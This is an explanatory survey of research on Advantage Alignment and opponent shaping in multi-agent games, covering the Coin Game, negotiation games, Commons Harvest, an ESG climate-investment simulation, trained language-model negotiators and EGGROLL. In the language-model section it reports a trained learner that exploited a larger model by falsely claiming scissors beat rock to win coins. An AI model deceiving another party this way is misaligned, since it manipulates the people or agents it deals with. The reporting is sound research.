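Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with LOQA, POLA, M-FOS, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector in a Coin Game league. They report the penalty for losing a coin of one's own colour as 3, whereas the earlier papers used 2. Ten agents of each type played ten of every other type, with 50 games per pairing. Advantage Alignment performed about as well as LOQA. Its agents cooperated with each other and with the unconditional cooperator, and the constant defector could not exploit them. The main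 gain on this small game was speed, as training took 30 minutes on an A100, compared with about 2 hours for LOQA in its own paper.

### The Negotiation Game

In the original Negotiation Game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a set of items, and each knows only its own values for the items. Duque and colleagues changed the game so that both agents bid once, at the same time, and every negotiation yields a reward. They also made the values public, because Advantage Alignment learns about the opponent's rewards and would otherwise have an unfair advantage over PPO.

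Each agent bids between 0 and 5 for each item. If the agent bids $p_a$ for an item it values at $v_a$, and the opponent bids $p_o$, the agent's reward is

$$r_a = \frac{p_a\, v_a}{\max(5,\ p_a + p_o)}$$

Each agent's share of the item is its bid divided by the sum of the bids, or by 5 if the sum is less than 5, in which case part of the item goes to waste. Without this minimum, two bids of 1 would have the same result as two bids of 5.

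Every item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. A cooperator bids 5 for the items it values more and 1 for the rest, and a defector bids 5 for everything. With one item of each kind, the rule gives the following total rewards, with the agent's reward listed first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| Agent defects | 4.67, 2.67 | 3.00, 3.00 |

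This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting always raises the agent's payoff by 0.33 and lowers the opponent's by 1.67. Unlike in the standard version, agents can also cooperate partially by choosing any bid between full cooperation and full defection.

PPO agents learned to bid high for every item and did badly against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well among themselves, but they never learned to retaliate, so ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and protected themselves against a constant defector. In the sample games that Duque and colleagues show, two Advantage Alignment agents bid high at first and gradually moved towards cooperation, which made them more cautious than tit-for-tat.

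Training in this game was unstable, so Duque and colleagues could not use the final version of each agent. They used the version from the point in training when the agent and its opponent had earned the most. They weren't certain of the cause, but the instability seemed to start when bids clustered near the maximum of 5. The results therefore show that the method can find a cooperative strategy in this game, but not that it reliably keeps that strategy as training continues.

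### Commons Harvest Open

The largest test was Commons Harvest Open, a game from the Melting Pot suite in which seven agents pick apples from six bushes and can zap each other. Each apple is worth one point. An apple is more likely to grow back if there are others nearby, and it never does if there are none. Every agent gains by picking quickly, but if all do so, the bushes die out. The agents see only their immediate surroundings, as raw pixels, whereas the theory assumes that every player sees the whole state.

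With more than two players, Duque and colleagues replace the opponent's advantage in the formula with the sum of all the other players' advantages. If past play has gone badly for the agent, the added term favours actions that hurt the others as a group. It doesn't single out the player who caused the harm, so the agent's network has to learn to tell defectors and cooperators apart in some other way. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* later used the same form of the term for its climate simulations.

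During training, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions of it. In the evaluation, five copies played with two greedy agents that Melting Pot provides. The score is the average reward of the five copies, scaled so that a random player scores 0 and an agent trained for a billion steps to exploit others scores 1.

Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios. The next best method, ordinary PPO, scored 0.94. PPO with summed rewards scored 0.39, which fits its failure to retaliate in the Negotiation Game. In recordings of the games, Advantage Alignment agents kept more bushes alive for longer than agents trained with either kind of PPO.

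The score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, which Duque and colleagues evaluated 100 times. This follows the rules of the Melting Pot contest and is a fair way to find the best available agent, but it gives little indication of how often a run succeeds. The success rate matters because the method also had trouble with stability in the Negotiation Game.

The outcome also depends heavily on $\beta$. In the derivation, $\beta$ describes how strongly the opponent responds to its Q-values, but in practice researchers choose it by trial. Duque and colleagues compared three values. At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, each agent guarded a bush, zapped any agent that came near and picked its own apples with moderate restraint. This was the strategy that scored 1.63. At 2, most runs produced agents that moved around fixed paths and ate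 only some of the apples on each bush. These agents earned the highest return as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them, and they did poorly in the evaluation.

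## Climate investment, language models and work at Oxford, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, Duque and his colleagues at Mila applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of climate investment and to language models that negotiate in text. He also contributed to two papers led from Oxford, on other ways to train large models and large populations of agents.

### Climate investment

Hou, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *InvestESG*, presented a simulation for studying rules that make companies disclose their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. By default it has five companies and three investors and runs for 100 years. Each year, every investor chooses which companies to fund, and every company chooses what share of its capital to spend on reducing climate change. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought can each strike in any year and destroy part of the companies' capital. The probability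 of an event of type $e$ in year $t$ is

$$P^e_t = P^e_0 + \frac{\mu_e\, t}{1 + \lambda_e U_t}$$

Here $P^e_0$ is the starting probability and $\mu_e$ sets how fast the risk grows if nobody acts. $U_t$ is the total all companies have spent on mitigation so far, and $\lambda_e$ is how much each dollar helps. A company pays for its own mitigation, but the lower risk benefits all of them. Hou and colleagues therefore described the simulation as a social dilemma.

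*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, which has Duque and Razvan Ciuca as equal first authors and appeared at ICLR in 2026, examines whether this is true. It compares two derivatives with respect to $u^i$, the share of capital that company $i$ spends on mitigation:

$$\frac{d}{du^i}\,\mathbb{E}\left[K^i\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d}{du^i}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k K^k\Big]$$

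The first, the private gradient, is the effect on the company's own expected capital $K^i$. The second, the social gradient, is the effect on the expected capital of all companies. Both include the cost to company $i$, but the social gradient is always larger because it also counts the losses that other companies avoid.

If $\lambda$ is very low, both gradients are negative and mitigation is a waste of money for everyone. If $\lambda$ is high enough, the private gradient turns positive and even selfish companies mitigate. In between, mitigation benefits the group but not the company that pays for it, which makes the game a social dilemma. The proof covers a simplified version of the game, in which investors never move their money and no company has mitigated before. It shows that this middle range exists, but not where it lies in the full simulation.

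Duque, Ciuca and colleagues looked for it by training PPO agents. They used the price of anarchy, the best total reward the players could achieve together divided by their total in the worst Nash equilibrium. At the original settings it was close to 1, so selfish play barely reduced the group's total reward. Total wealth and mitigation barely changed when investors had an ESG incentive so strong that they practically ignored their own profits. Hou and colleagues had defined cooperation as spending 0.5% of capital on mitigation. Companies that did so ended with a total market wealth of about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for the PPO agents.

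The team then tried multiplying $\lambda$ by 50, 70 and 100. They settled on 70, where agents with different ESG incentives behaved most differently.

The original $\lambda$ was chosen so that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1.5°C scenario would require $2.3 trillion of mitigation spending a year. Risk depends on $\lambda$ times total spending, so in the scaled version about $33 billion a year would have the same effect. Real mitigation is not 70 times cheaper than the original estimate, although Duque, Ciuca and colleagues argue that the scaling makes the simulation reflect the real-world dilemma. The dilemma may be missing at the original settings because the simulation counts only the wealth of companies and investors, which leaves out much of the damage from climate change. The scaled version is a reasonable test of training methods, but it gives little guidance on how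 much real companies should spend.

In that version, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than all the PPO agents, including those with ESG incentives, and spent the least on mitigation. The final climate risk was the same, a 48% chance of at least one damaging event in the last year. This was the lowest possible risk in the simulation, where mitigation can't reduce risk below its starting level. Advantage Alignment agents spent only when the risk peaked and shared the cost, while PPO agents spent erratically throughout and capital became concentrated in fewer companies.

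Selfish players in a social dilemma normally contribute too little, but here even PPO agents with no ESG incentive spent too much. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better timing and coordination, and less from overcoming selfishness. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one network and all investors shared another, which made training more stable. Sharing networks hurt PPO, so the team compared each method in its best-performing setup.

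PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards to raise total wealth fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept finding about the same solution with up to ten agents. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues suspect that the more agents there are, the harder it is to tell whose action raised the total.

They also argue that Advantage Alignment starts with a bias towards cooperation. As a policy improves, the network that estimates its future rewards lags behind and so underestimates them, which makes the agent's advantages positive on average. Positive past advantages lead the method to favour actions that help the other agents, much as summed rewards would. The bias fades as the estimates catch up. This may help agents avoid mutual defection early in training, but it doesn't explain why Advantage Alignment did better than summed rewards,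 which favour helping the others throughout training.

### Language models

The small networks in Duque's earlier experiments had no prior knowledge of how to behave towards others, whereas language models have already learned human social norms. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025), on which Duque is the fourth of six authors, tests whether these norms survive reinforcement learning. The team trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, with each agent maximising its own reward. Every model became greedy in every game. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them cooperated less after training than before.

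The team designed one of the games, Trust-and-Split, so that players need to talk. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to take. The split rule from the Negotiation Game determines their shares. The players see each other's hands and proposals before the next round, so they can punish a lie or a greedy proposal.

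If both players are honest and the one with the winning hand takes every coin, that player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing. Each player wins half the time, so each averages 50 points a round. If both demand everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5. The greedy models told the truth about their hands but then demanded all the coins.

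#### Changes to the training method

Value networks, which are usually used to estimate advantages, have been unreliable for language models. A common alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average. In a game with many turns, the prompt includes everything said so far, and sampling several continuations at every turn would take too much compute.

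Piche and colleagues instead play $K$ complete games from the same random seed, so that the players get the same hands in each. They estimate the advantage in round $t$ of game $k$ as

$$A_t^{(k)} \approx G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)}$$

where $G_t$ is the agent's discounted reward from round $t$ onwards. If this is 40 in one game and 30, 30 and 20 in three others, the advantage in the first game is $40 - 26.7 = 13.3$. The comparison removes the luck of the deal. It is still approximate, because the conversations in the four games may have gone in different directions by then.

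The agent plays half of its games against the current model and half against earlier versions stored in a buffer. Storing many versions takes little space because training changes only the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the main model.

The two additions help in different games. Without the buffer, agents went back to greedy play in a negotiation game that has no messages, but did just as well in Trust-and-Split. Without the group comparison, their Trust-and-Split score fell from 41.3 to 27.0, but their score in the other game hardly changed. These tests used only three runs per setting.

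#### Results

The table shows average Trust-and-Split rewards per round for agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B, over eight training runs. The greedy agents come from ordinary training, and the cooperators from training on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Greedy with itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
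| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Cooperators do best among themselves, but greedy agents heavily exploit them. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent does worse than another Advantage Alignment agent would, scoring 30.0 rather than 41.6. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either negotiation game.

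The eight runs behind the 41.6 average differed widely. Two turned greedy, and if they scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model gave its own words when generating text drifted from those used in training, which led to bad updates and broken output. When Piche and colleagues trained another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs diverged after about 400 steps. Separate tuning might fix this, but so far the method has worked only on Qwen-2.5.

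If the weight $\beta$ is too high, agents can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, which exploits the "spiteful" case of the original method. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play in each game.

They also tested whether a new learner could exploit a fixed opponent. The learner, again based on Qwen-2.5-7B, first played against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run, a learner also exploited GPT-5 nano. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of learner ended up cooperating.

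This is good evidence that the trained agent's strategy makes cooperation the best response. It is weaker evidence about large models in general, because neither GPT model had practised the game and both used little reasoning. Current models may be much harder to fool.

All three games have only two players. Training requires the other agent's advantages, although the finished agent plays without them. A developer can compute these advantages when it trains copies of its own model together, but usually not when it trains against another company's agent, because it can't see that agent's rewards.

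### Other approaches

Two other teams have proposed methods that don't need the other agent's advantages. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the meta-game approach of M-FOS to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, gives the agent a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. The opponent learns after every 20-round episode, while the shaping agent updates only after five episodes.

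In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaping agent earned 3.96 a round and its opponent 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 each. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, shaping raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. Shaping can therefore produce exploitation or cooperation, depending on the game. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a single model with 2 billion parameters, which chose between two actions by producing one token. This setting is much simpler than Trust-and-Split.

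In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that special shaping methods are unnecessary. At Google, they trained agents that could remember the whole game. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against random fixed strategies. It was never told which opponent it faced, so it had to work this out during play and adapt.

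Adapting in this way makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, because an opponent can reward it for accepting an unfair deal. When two agents tried to extort each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew who their opponent was, ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues list Advantage Alignment among methods that differentiate through the opponent's learning steps, but it was designed to avoid doing so. They are right that it relies on a fixed assumption about the opponent, which their own approach doesn't need. However, they tested their approach only in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with small networks, so it isn't clear whether it would work for language models in a game like Trust-and-Split.

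### Papers with Oxford groups

Duque shares first authorship equally with two others on *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training large models without backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients. It builds on evolution strategies, which try many random changes to a model's weights and then move the weights towards the changes that scored best. Normally each change needs its own full set of random numbers, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models. The paper's version, EGGROLL, builds each change to a weight matrix from two thin matrices. In the simplest case, a change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The GPU can then process the shared weights for all the variants in one efficient batch. The sum of many such changes can still alter the matrix in every direction.

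This made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies, and up to 91% as fast as just running the model. With 1,048,576 variants per update, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that uses only integers to a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size reached 3.58, but EGGROLL needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. EGGROLL was more competitive at improving existing models. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. That model's design suits EGGROLL because it leaves memory free for more variants. On Qwen models, the two methods performed about equally. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) introduced a version that tests each random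 change once instead of twice. It did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons and was not significantly worse in the others.

The second paper, *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026), studies populations so large that each agent responds only to the overall distribution of the others, as an investor responds to a market price. Duque is the fifth of its twelve authors, and Mila lists it as a spotlight at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. No single agent can influence the rest, so opponent shaping has no role, and the aim is to find a Nash equilibrium. The method calculates exactly how individuals move between states but samples only the shocks that hit everyone at once. Agents remember public information, such as past prices, but not their own histories, which would be too numerous to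 track.

The method converged about ten times faster than standard reinforcement learning. In a test where agents gather near a beach bar that may suddenly close, they learned to move away just before it might close, unlike agents without memory. In a model of a whole economy, the agents learned to spend their savings near the end. Wibault and colleagues give no guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, but it converged stably in all their experiments.
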